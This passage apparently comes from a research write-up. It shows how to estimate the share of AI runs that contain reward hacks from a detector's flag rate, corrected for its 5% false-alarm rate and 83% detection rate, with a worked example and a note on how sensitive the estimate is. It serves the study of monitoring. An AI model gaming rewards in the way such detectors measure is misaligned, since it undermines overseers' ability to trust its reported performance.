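share of runs hacked = (share of runs flagged − false-alarm rate) / (share of hacks caught − false-alarm rate)

If the small detector flags 5.78% of runs, the estimated share of runs that contain hacks is (0.0578 − 0.05)/(0.83 − 0.05), or 1%. The 5% false-alarm rate comes from null cases, and the 83% detection rate comes from known hacks. The estimate is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If that rate were really 5.5%, only about 0.4% of runs would contain hacks, and if it were 5.8%, there might be none.
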